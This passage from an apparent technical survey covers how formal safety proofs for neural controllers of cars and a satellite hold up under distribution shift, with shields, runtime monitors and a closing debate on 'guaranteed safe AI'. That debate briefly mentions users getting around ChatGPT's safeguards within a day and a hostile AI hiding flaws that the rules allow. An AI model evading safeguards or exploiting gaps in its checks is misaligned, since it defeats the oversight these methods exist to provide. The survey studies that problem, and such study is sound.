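Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the danger in simulation by removing five rays at random near the turn. One verified DDPG controller was then safe in only 24% of runs, and an unverified one in 51%. Two verified TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83%. Results in the real uncovered hallway were similar, with 0, 4, 9 and 9 safe runs out of 10, respectively. Engineers could therefore have found the problem without a real car, but only if they had thought to simulate missing rays, a pattern Ivanov and colleagues took from a scan that had led to a real crash.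 The team also tried to train a network that could cope with such faults, but neither DDPG nor TD3 produced one.

### Whether verification predicted the crashes

Whether a controller had a proof was a poor predictor of whether it would crash. With the reflective surfaces uncovered, controllers with a proof were safe in 47 of 70 runs (67%), and those without one were safe in 29 of 50 (58%).

The difficulty of the proof looks like a better predictor. Controllers proved with the widest intervals were safe in 90% of runs, while those that needed narrower intervals, or that the tool could not verify even at 0.1 cm, were safe in 37%. A plausible reason is that if a network's steering changes a lot with a small change in the laser readings, the enclosing sets grow quickly and the tool needs narrow intervals. Such a network is also likely to steer badly when some of its readings are wrong. Ivanov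 and colleagues also suggest that a network that needs narrower intervals may be less robust.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of proof difficulty from that of the training method. All the controllers proved with 0.5 cm intervals were trained with TD3, and all those that were harder to verify were trained with DDPG. The training method alone predicts the crashes about as well, with 54 safe runs out of 60 for TD3 and 22 out of 60 for DDPG. Among the DDPG controllers the relationship reverses, because the two with proofs did much worse than the four without. The six TD3 controllers all had the same result, nine safe runs out of ten.

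The samples are also small. Nine safe runs out of ten are consistent with a true safety probability anywhere between 55% and 99.7%. The comparison depends on 12 controllers, not 120 independent tests, because repeated runs of one network only show how that network behaves. A better experiment would train many controllers with one algorithm and compare how hard each is to verify with how often it crashes.

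In a larger simulation of the same car and turn, Cleaveland and colleagues ran each of six controllers 50,000 times with ideal laser readings, with missing rays, and with readings from a generator trained on real scans. For each case they estimated the risk level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. By this measure, all six controllers were safe with ideal readings and unsafe with the other two kinds. The controller with the lowest risk on ideal readings had the highest risk on the generated ones.

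Across the six controllers, the rank correlation between risk with ideal readings and risk with generated readings is −0.37. The correlation between risk with missing rays and risk with generated readings is 0.6. Six controllers are too few for a firm conclusion, but these correlations suggest that a crude simulation of the right fault is more useful for choosing a controller than a precise simulation that omits it.

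In the same experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues estimated the Δ required by the bound in an earlier section, which is the greatest distance between a run in the model and the corresponding run in the real system. They compared runs with missing rays to runs with generated readings from the same starting conditions. To cover 90% of runs, they needed a Δ of 0.78 to 1.9 m, depending on the controller. The hallway is 1.5 m wide, according to *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), so a car on a straight section is never more than 0.75 m from the nearest wall. With a Δ this large, the bound counts every run as a possible failure. The resulting limits on risk were correct but 12 to 21 times the risk the researchers measured directly.

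Nominal performance predicted performance under domain shift better for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Cleaveland and colleagues tested four controllers in a simplified model and in a detailed physics simulator, and only the best two swapped places in the ranking. But the worst controller met the requirement in at least 90% of runs in the simplified model and in fewer than 90% in the physics simulator.

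### Later work on the racing car

Once engineers know about a fault, they can add it to the model. Waite, Robey and colleagues did this in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), using 115 of the real runs from 2019. They trained a network to predict from position and heading which rays would reflect, and set those readings to the maximum range. In simulations with this model, four of the 2019 controllers were safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of runs, compared with 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% in the real hallway.

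Waite and colleagues used Verisig to prove that one of the TD3 controllers takes the turn safely despite the modelled reflections, with the help of another network that cleans up the sensor readings. The proof needed 8,236 intervals at an average of three hours each, or nearly three years of processor time. The proof's value depends on how accurately the learned model predicts reflections, but they used all their data to train the model and had no separate runs to test it on. The steering angle produced from the model's readings was usually close to the one produced from real readings, but it was sometimes wrong by the full 30-degree range. They left a test of the verified system on a real car to future work.

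Other researchers have simplified the problem. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* includes a simulated car with 21 laser rays, but the car moves between positions on a grid. In the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the controllers receive the system's state, or quantities calculated from it, rather than laser scans.

*Safety Monitoring* tries to predict collisions while the controller runs, instead of proving the controller safe. The researchers tested their monitor on a DDPG controller from the 2019 study, with three or five rays missing or with noise added to the readings. The long-run frequency of its prediction errors is guaranteed under any shift, as in the adaptive conformal prediction described earlier. But it predicts only five steps ahead, which is half a second at the original ten steps per second, and the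 car travels 1.2 m in that time. It also needs the exact positions of the car and the walls, which the controller never receives.

### A proved braking rule for highway driving

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) addressed a published challenge in which a neural network drives a car on a simulated highway. They proved a rule for keeping a safe distance in a single lane, then used it to check the network's actions.

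Suppose that the controlled car travels at speed v behind another car at speed w. The car ahead can brake at up to B, but the controlled car can count on only a weaker braking rate, b. Let g be the distance between their front bumpers and L the length of a car. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. If the controlled car brakes immediately, it avoids a collision when

g + w²/(2B) > L + v²/(2b).

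The controller may act only once every T seconds, so any acceleration *a* it chooses could last that long. In that time the car travels vT + *a*T²/2 and reaches a speed of v + *a*T, from which it needs another (v + *a*T)²/(2b) metres to stop. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the condition for a safe action:

g + w²/(2B) > L + v²/(2b) + (1 + *a*/b)(vT + *a*T²/2).

(A separate case covers a car that would stop within T seconds.)

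For example, suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², with a car length of 5 m and one second between decisions. Braking is safe if the gap is more than 5 m. Holding the speed requires more than 35 m, and accelerating at 5 m/s² requires more than 70 m. If the controlled car is guaranteed to brake at only 4 m/s², braking requires more than 27.5 m.

Prebet and colleagues used the proof assistant KeYmaera X to show that a car that follows this rule never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. The first inequality is an invariant that must hold at the start. The braking force and the time between decisions can vary within their limits during the run. The proof assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than B or moves backwards. They also proved a corresponding rule for avoiding a car behind, but their tests cover only the car ahead.

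### The network with and without the rule

The first network, which had no proof of safety, chose between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. It never crashed in 1,000 runs with the simulator's default traffic. Prebet and colleagues then made the car ahead brake hard and limited the controlled car to its weakest guaranteed braking. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, even though the braking rule could have prevented a collision from every starting state.

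The other cars in the default traffic follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which was developed to study congestion. They rarely brake hard, so the network got little practice responding to hard braking. It was also trained with full braking power. The test changed both the other driver's behaviour and the car's own brakes, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Local sensitivity would not have helped predict this result, because it averages over failing runs and the default traffic produced no crashes. A worst-case bound would have been more informative. The car ahead behaves so differently in the two environments that the total variation distance between them is presumably close to 1, and so is the bound on the failure probability. Such bounds were far too pessimistic for the braking car with a lower mean deceleration, but here the actual failure rate nearly reached the bound.

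Prebet and colleagues applied the braking rule to the network in two ways. A monitor replaced any action that broke the rule with braking. A shield chose the network's highest-ranked action among those that the rule allowed. (Earlier sections use "shield" in a broader sense that covers both.) The table combines results from their paper with the default-traffic results from their presentation. The reward is the score that the network learned to maximise.

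| Traffic | Network alone | With the monitor | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No crashes; reward 17.63 | No crashes; reward 16.72 | No crashes; reward 17.63 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 996 crashes; reward 5.44 | No crashes; reward 16.47 | No crashes; reward 16.47 |

The monitor reduced the reward in default traffic by about 5%, and the shield didn't reduce it. The proof would rule out crashes if the simulator followed the model.

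*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports a similar benefit from a shield that uses reachability analysis. In 2,000 traffic scenarios, the shield reduced collisions from 10 to none, and the share of runs that reached their goal rose from 95.35% to 96.25%.

### Which parts had a proof

KeYmaera X checked the braking rule and the steps that turned it into a formula for the network's inputs and outputs. The formula depends on other software to convert the network's choice into the correct acceleration. A tool called VeriPhy can generate a monitor with a proof that the compiled program evaluates such a formula correctly, including its rounding. Prebet and colleagues instead used their own Python monitor, which has no such proof, and they did not verify the simulator.

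Shields of this kind normally include a model monitor, which checks whether the latest change in the environment was possible under the model. For example, if the car ahead brakes harder than B, its motion falls outside the model and the proof no longer applies. In early tests, the simulator departed from the model so often that a full model monitor would have switched off the shield in most states.

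Prebet and colleagues therefore reduced the check to whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They also had to relax the invariant's speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the maximum. These changes let the shield keep operating, but the reduced check no longer detected every violation of the proof's assumptions. The shield's record of no crashes is therefore partly a test result and not guaranteed by the proof alone.

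The actions also had different meanings in the simulator and the challenge's written specification. According to the specification, "brake" slows the car. In the simulator's supplied configuration, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowered the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated. A shield that relied on this action in an emergency could have caused a crash. Prebet and colleagues changed the configuration to match the specification and trained new networks, so their results do not apply to the networks supplied with the challenge.

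### No crashes in testing, thousands of counterexamples

Prebet and colleagues also tried to verify the first network without a monitor or shield. In 3.6 hours, their tool found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network broke the braking rule. Simulations started from examples in these regions produced 538 crashes in default traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, whereas the 1,000 ordinary runs had produced none.

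A second network was trained to improve on the first. In each control step of training, a car had a 15% chance of beginning emergency braking, and 80% of the training runs started in states that satisfied the invariant. The network had only two layers of 16 neurons, to make verification easier. Both cars could always brake at 5 m/s². The network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with emergency braking, but the verifier found 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked hard.

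These results are compatible because the test runs and the verifier covered different starting states. Prebet and colleagues suspect that the simulator generates only a small part of the states the specification allows, while the verifier searched all of them. They also reduced traffic density to get enough starting states that satisfied the invariant. Under that distribution, the test bounds the failure probability at 0.3% with 95% confidence, and the dangerous regions could easily have a total probability below that. They might be much more common in denser traffic.

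The number of regions is a poor measure of risk because it depends on how the verifier divides up the inputs, and one large region can matter more than thousands of tiny ones. To calculate a failure probability from the regions, engineers would need to know how likely inputs from each one are in the traffic they care about.

### Crashes caused by the time step

Some of the crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 of the cases in default traffic and 40 of those with hard braking, the controlled car crashed even when it braked from the start. The cause was the simulator's approximation of continuous motion.

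The simulator uses Euler's method, which treats speed as constant during each short time step. For a braking car, the simplest version multiplies the speed at the start of the step by the length of the step, and only then reduces the speed. Because the car is actually slowing throughout the step, this overstates the distance it travels. With steps of Δt seconds, the stopping distance becomes approximately

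v²/(2*a*) + vΔt/2.

Braking at 4.9 m/s², the car from earlier sections should stop after 40.82 m, just short of the obstacle at 41 m. In a simulation with ten steps per second, it needs 41.82 m and crashes, but with 100 steps per second it stops in time, after 40.92 m. At ten steps per second, the braking needed to avoid a crash rises from 4.878 to 5 m/s², which nearly triples the nominal crash probability, from 0.000011 to 0.000032.

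The error can also make crashes seem less likely than they are. If the program updates the speed before the position, it subtracts vΔt/2 from the stopping distance instead of adding it. At ten steps per second, the crash threshold then falls to about 4.76 m/s², and the estimated crash probability falls to about a third of its true value. Two simulators with the same equations and time step can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of eight.

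Prebet and colleagues compared simulations with 10 and 100 steps per second. With smaller steps, the crashes that had occurred despite braking disappeared, while almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained. Comparing step sizes is therefore an easy way to tell numerical errors from real ones. A shield would presumably not have prevented the false crashes in the coarse simulation, because the safest action it could choose was to brake. Sasaki and colleagues also use Euler's method, to define the discrete-time versions of their problems in the 2026 verification competition. A proof for such a version applies to the approximate motion, and the continuous system may behave differently.

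Smaller time steps do not remove random variation, which caused the TurtleBot's collisions described in the previous section. Sangeerth and colleagues list sensor noise, motor delays and uncertain physical parameters as common sources of such variation.

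## Arguments about what verification can guarantee under shift

Formally verified controllers crashed in a real hallway, while a formally verified braking rule prevented every crash on a simulated highway that broke some of the proof's assumptions. Sceptics and enthusiasts about verification can each cite one of these results. Both rely on premises that engineers can examine one at a time.

### Whether broken assumptions make a proof worthless

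The sceptic's argument goes like this:

1. A proof guarantees safety only while its assumptions hold.
2. Deployment breaks some of those assumptions.
3. When an assumption breaks, the system stops being safe.
4. A proof is therefore little help in judging a deployed system.

The opening premise is true by the definition of a certificate, and even strong supporters of verification accept that deployment breaks assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, calls for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, but it also says developers should assume distribution shift will occur, partly because powerful AI creates unprecedented situations.

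A verified controller can remain safe where its guarantee no longer applies, though how often it does varies widely. Of the runs outside the certified set, 35% fail for the braking car at its nominal mean, but only 0.0016% fail for the verified MountainCar controller. In the hallway with its reflective surfaces uncovered, five of the verified controllers crashed in 10% of runs and the other two in 90%.

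A system can stay safe even if its certificate is false. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, studied barrier certificates for a satellite approaching another satellite. A verifier had shown that one of these certificates was wrong somewhere in the state space. When they checked only the states the satellite could reach in the next 4 seconds, they found no problem in 318 of 323 runs. When they looked 20 seconds ahead, the number of runs without a problem fell to 142.

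A weaker version of the sceptic's argument still holds, because many current proofs cover so few conditions that nearly every real run falls outside them. This is a reason to measure the failure rate outside those conditions, rather than to ignore the proofs. Testing also depends on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening. If other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, that record may no longer predict the failure rate.

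### Whether verification narrows the problem

Supporters of verification can make the smaller claim that it can reduce the amount of testing needed. If no run inside the certified set can fail, all the remaining risk lies outside it, so engineers can concentrate their tests there. For the braking car, 1,000 simulated runs outside the set estimate the crash probability as accurately as about 49 million ordinary runs.

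To use this approach, engineers have to know how often the environment leaves the certified set. For example, to show that the deceleration falls below 5 m/s² less than once in 10,000 runs, without assuming a normal distribution, they need about 30,000 independent measurements with none below 5 m/s². They can take these measurements without running the controller, and the results apply to every controller that might use the same roads.

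The premise that nothing fails inside the set is harder to justify. It holds only if the simulator matches the model, and brake delays, reflected laser rays and coarse time steps have all made it false. Engineers can test it by simulating conditions inside the set, but ordinary runs would soon cancel the saving. It would take 300,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure probability inside the set is at most 0.00001, which is about a third of the nominal probability of leaving it.

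A targeted test needs far fewer runs when the gap only moves the edge of the safe region. With a brake delay of a tenth of a second, the car crashes at any deceleration below 5.13. If engineers pick decelerations at random between 5 and 5.2, 64% of the runs crash, and the chance that none of ten runs crashes is less than one in 25,000. Testing near the edge would not help with reflected laser rays, which can cause a crash far from it. Engineers can also measure the gap and include it in the proof, for example with a simulation-gap function, but this makes the certified set smaller.

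None of this covers an effect missing from both the model and the simulator. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system, the model should cover all future effects that matter to the safety requirement, and overestimate them where feasible. A verifier cannot check whether the model meets that condition, because it has only the model to work with. The narrowing argument is therefore strongest for systems such as brakes, where engineers have studied the physics for a long time, and weakest where nobody has a full list of what can go wrong.

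### Whether a wider certified set solves the problem

Enlarging the certified set cannot raise the probability that the system leaves it, whatever the distribution. If the danger is outside the set, engineers could therefore enlarge it until no plausible shift would take the system outside. This approach also requires that verifying such a large set is feasible and that some useful controller is safe throughout it, and both premises are much less certain.

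To illustrate how much computation checking a certificate can take, Henzinger and colleagues use the simplest method, which tests the certificate on a grid of points. If each dimension needs 100 points, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion. Every environment parameter that may vary adds another dimension.

Better tools avoid grids, but they can also become slow as certificates grow. In the satellite study, checking a certificate with two layers of eight neurons took 50 seconds, and one with four such layers took 253 seconds. With eight layers of 16 neurons, the tool had returned no answer after two hours. A larger certificate with 16 layers took only 6 seconds because it was invalid and the tool found a counterexample.

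AI may greatly reduce the work of verification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes that AI search for certificates and that a small, trusted program check them. Ammann expects checking to take far less work than searching. That may be true, but the two-hour timeout occurred during checking, when the certificate was already available.

Proving safety for a wider range of behaviours requires a more cautious controller, however much computing is available. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people in a model by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. The proved highway rule does this for the driver ahead, who may brake at any rate up to a limit. In the earlier example with both cars at 30 m/s, the car behind may hold its speed if the gap is more than 35 m. If the rule also had to cover a car ahead that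 stops instantly, perhaps by hitting a barrier, the gap would have to be more than 125 m, and in heavy traffic other cars would keep moving into it.

A cautious safeguard can even increase failures if it has not been proven safe. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) tests safeguards for a simulated car overtaking another vehicle with oncoming traffic. The main controller ignored the other vehicles and failed in 46% of runs. A safeguard predicted how much safety margin a learned backup controller could maintain, subtracted an allowance for error, and handed control to the backup if the result was zero or less.

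Tabbara and colleagues trained five safeguards that differed only in their random starting weights, and ran each 50 times. The failure rate rose with the size of the allowance, from 2% of runs at the smallest (0.87) to 22% at the largest (2.37). They attribute this to large allowances switching control to the backup early, in states it rarely met in training. But a large allowance also indicates a poor predictor, because its size is based on the predictor's past errors. Five safeguards are too few to separate the two effects.

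Under some conditions, no controller is safe. At 20 m/s and 41 m from an obstacle, a car that can brake at only 4 m/s² will hit it whatever the controller does, so no verifier can add that condition to the certified set. The car can avoid the collision only by reaching that point at a lower speed. On ice that allows 1 m/s², that speed would have to be below about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h. A designer who wants one proof for all weather can either limit the car to that speed all year or have it slow down when it detects ice, in which case the proof depends on the ice detector.

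Widening the certified set is still worthwhile where a safe and useful controller exists. This can take years of processor time, and sensitivity results can help engineers focus it on parameters whose shifts often lead to failure.

### Whether sensitivity measured in simulation is circular

Engineers often build the simulator and the model used for verification from the same equations and the same assumptions about which effects matter. An effect they overlook is then missing from both, so the failures it causes appear in neither the proof nor the simulated runs, and varying the simulator's parameters will not reveal them. On this view, using a simulator to test how well a verified guarantee holds under domain shift is circular.

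The objection is correct about forgotten effects, but how much they matter depends on what engineers want to estimate. If both the model and the simulator omit the brake delay, the simulated crash probability is too low by a factor of eight. The simulator is much more accurate about how that probability changes with mean deceleration. The log derivative is −8.9 per m/s² in the simulator and −8.0 in reality. The delay moves the crash threshold, but crashes are still most likely in conditions where braking is difficult.

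Engineers can't count on controllers keeping the same safety ranking when conditions change. Reflections changed which of the racing car's controllers were dangerous, so rankings based on ideal laser readings were no use. A simulator written by other people is a partial check, since it will have different omissions. The highway simulator, for example, exposed a "brake" action that could make the car accelerate. For stronger evidence, engineers need data from the system in operation.

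### Checking the certificate while the system runs

At each control step, Henzinger and colleagues' monitor reads the system's current state and computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a short time. A verifier then checks the certificate only in that region, instead of over the whole state space. If the check fails, a backup can take over.

The monitor has to look ahead by two control steps plus the backup's reaction time. A check can take up to one step to finish, and its result has to remain valid for another step until the next result arrives. If every check so far has succeeded, the certificate's conditions hold along the system's actual path from the start until the end of the backup's reaction time.

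That guarantee holds only if the computed region contains the system's path, the verifier is correct, and every check finishes within one control step. In the satellite study, a step lasted 100 milliseconds and the checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. The guarantee depends on the slowest check, though, and Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks may take longer near the certificate's boundary. They also note that a backup may act too late if the system is already close to leaving its safe set.

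The monitor still uses a model to predict where the satellite can go, so it does not fully resolve the circularity objection. But it needs the model to be right only for the next few seconds, because it starts from a fresh observation ten times a second, whereas a conventional proof needs the model to be right for the whole flight. An effect missing from the model can still take the satellite outside the predicted region. Ammann's plan includes monitors that look for such effects by checking whether observations are consistent with the model.

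### Recertifying in the deployment environment

Tabbara and colleagues had another reason to distrust their original calibration. They had recorded runs with one rule for handing control to the backup, then deployed a more cautious rule. The new rule took the car into different states, so the safeguard itself caused a distribution shift.

Their remedy is to fix the complete system, run it N times from independent starting conditions drawn from the deployment distribution, and count the k failures. They describe the probability of a safe run by a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, whose 5% point is the exact binomial lower limit at 95% confidence. With all five safeguards combined, 2 of 50 test runs failed, so the failure probability could be as high as 12%.

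This method needs no model and makes no assumption about how the environment changed. But it needs as many independent runs as any other statistical certificate, all in the new environment, and some of them may end in real crashes. The certificate is no longer valid after the next shift. Tabbara and colleagues did all their runs in simulation, so their experiment demonstrates the statistics only there.

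### Testing a new controller before it acts

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) describes Dejavu, a method that avoids running an untested controller. It starts with a controller that already operates safely in the real environment. Engineers train a possible replacement in simulation, then use recordings of the old controller to estimate how the new one would perform.

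The estimate reweights the recordings by likelihood ratios, as in importance sampling, but here each ratio is the replacement controller's probability of taking a recorded action divided by the old controller's. If the replacement is twice as likely to take the action, the outcomes that follow count double. The ratios depend only on these two probabilities, so an inaccurate simulator cannot bias the estimate.

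Dejavu then bets against the hypothesis that the replacement is too costly. It starts with a capital of 1 and, after each recorded run, multiplies it by

1 + λ(m − Y),

where Y is the run's weighted cost, m is the cost limit (both on a scale from 0 to 1), and λ is a stake chosen before Y is known. Low costs increase the capital. If the replacement's true average cost is m or more, the capital cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Engineers can therefore check after every batch and deploy the replacement as soon as the capital reaches 1/α.

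Repeated tests would give unsafe controllers repeated chances to pass. Dejavu accounts for this by dividing a total error allowance into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than the whole. In the experiments, the allowance was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the possibility that the original controller was unsafe. So with probability at least 90%, no controller that Dejavu ever deploys exceeds the limit on expected cost. A bad simulator produces worse candidates and increases the data the tests need, but it doesn't weaken this guarantee.

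The conditions are demanding:

- The old controller must choose its actions with some randomness and sometimes take every action that the replacement might take. The racing-car networks always give the same steering angle for the same readings, so they could not fill this role.
- The likelihood ratios must stay below a known limit, and engineers must not use the test data to train or choose the replacement.
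- The recorded runs must be independent, and the real environment must not change.

The most important condition here is that the environment does not change after testing. Dejavu protects against a simulator that was wrong from the start, but not against a road that freezes after the test. Tangri and Calliess leave changing environments to future work.

The guarantee also concerns average cost, and applying it to rare failures would take a lot of data. Suppose a failure costs 1, the limit on average cost is 0.0001, and a run's weighted cost can be as high as 10. By the paper's lower bound, even a replacement that never fails would need about 800,000 recorded runs on average to pass its first test.

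Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmark tasks. They used a second simulator as the "real" environment and deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. Over 20 training runs per task, Dejavu's guarantee held, and it earned more reward than the other safe methods. Training directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward, but the deployed controllers often exceeded the cost limit.

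### Guaranteed safe AI

A similar dispute concerns whether the safety of advanced AI should rest on proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues want each powerful system to have a world model that describes how its actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may be absolute or may put an upper bound on the probability of harm.

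The best argument for a worst-case proof is that it covers every condition in its certified set, including those an attacker would pick. A failure probability assumes that conditions arise by chance. If an attacker can bring about even one condition that causes failure, it hardly matters how rare that condition was in testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

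Advocates of formal verification also cite the history of bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory in general more than it supports formal proof, since engineers also relied on safety margins and inspections. Bridge designers also were not trying to hide flaws that the rules allowed, as a hostile AI might.

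Dalrymple and colleagues dispute the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself be evidence that accurate world models are possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a planner needs to find only one course of action that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong.

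Omohundro and Tegmark concentrate on software and hardware, where the model can closely match the real system. Omohundro wants designers to build systems that provably prevent a specified class of attackers from, for example, extracting cryptographic keys. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes having AI write verified programs instead of deploying neural networks directly. By November 2025, AI succeeded in writing such programs for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

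The British programme, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and first directed by Dalrymple, has moved the same way. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI was advancing faster than expected and that work in information technology gives quicker feedback. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA does not give the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason, but the change takes the programme towards problems where domain shift is easier to control. Ammann, who now directs it, writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully.

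Critics point out that nobody has proved that a self-driving car will not crash on real roads, despite the money and lives at stake. Many of the worst AI risks also involve human bodies and minds, which are much harder to model than a car's brakes. A DNA synthesiser needs only a list to refuse a fixed set of pathogens, but to refuse every harmful sequence it would need a model of what any sequence could do to a person. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough for that, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, because a sequence's effect also depends on the state of the person's cells. Someone also has to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, which Ammann's plan lists as an unsolved problem.

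Some critics mainly object that the claims made for verification are too strong. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as part of a portfolio of methods but thinks that many papers substantially over-claim. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, sees fundamental limits, and reports that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This result is not decisive by itself, because verifying common kinds of neural network is also NP-complete, and competition tools still solve many large cases.

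Sensitivity results bear on one premise in this debate, that a proof about an imperfect world model still gives useful assurance about the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple formula for that assurance. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A system that acts once a second for a year takes about 32 million steps, so to keep its failure probability below one in 10,000, the model could be wrong in no more than about three steps in a trillion.

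The formula is so strict because it treats every modelling error as a failure. The braking-car model omits the brake delay, so it is wrong in every run and the formula guarantees nothing, yet the car crashes in only 0.009% of nominal runs. Leaving out reflected laser rays was far more dangerous for some of the racing-car controllers. Measuring sensitivity is a way to find out which modelling errors are harmful. So far, researchers have done this mainly for cars, aircraft and small robots, where they can define failure and simulate it. If nobody can yet specify the possible harms of an AI system, its failure probability is undefined and cannot be differentiated.
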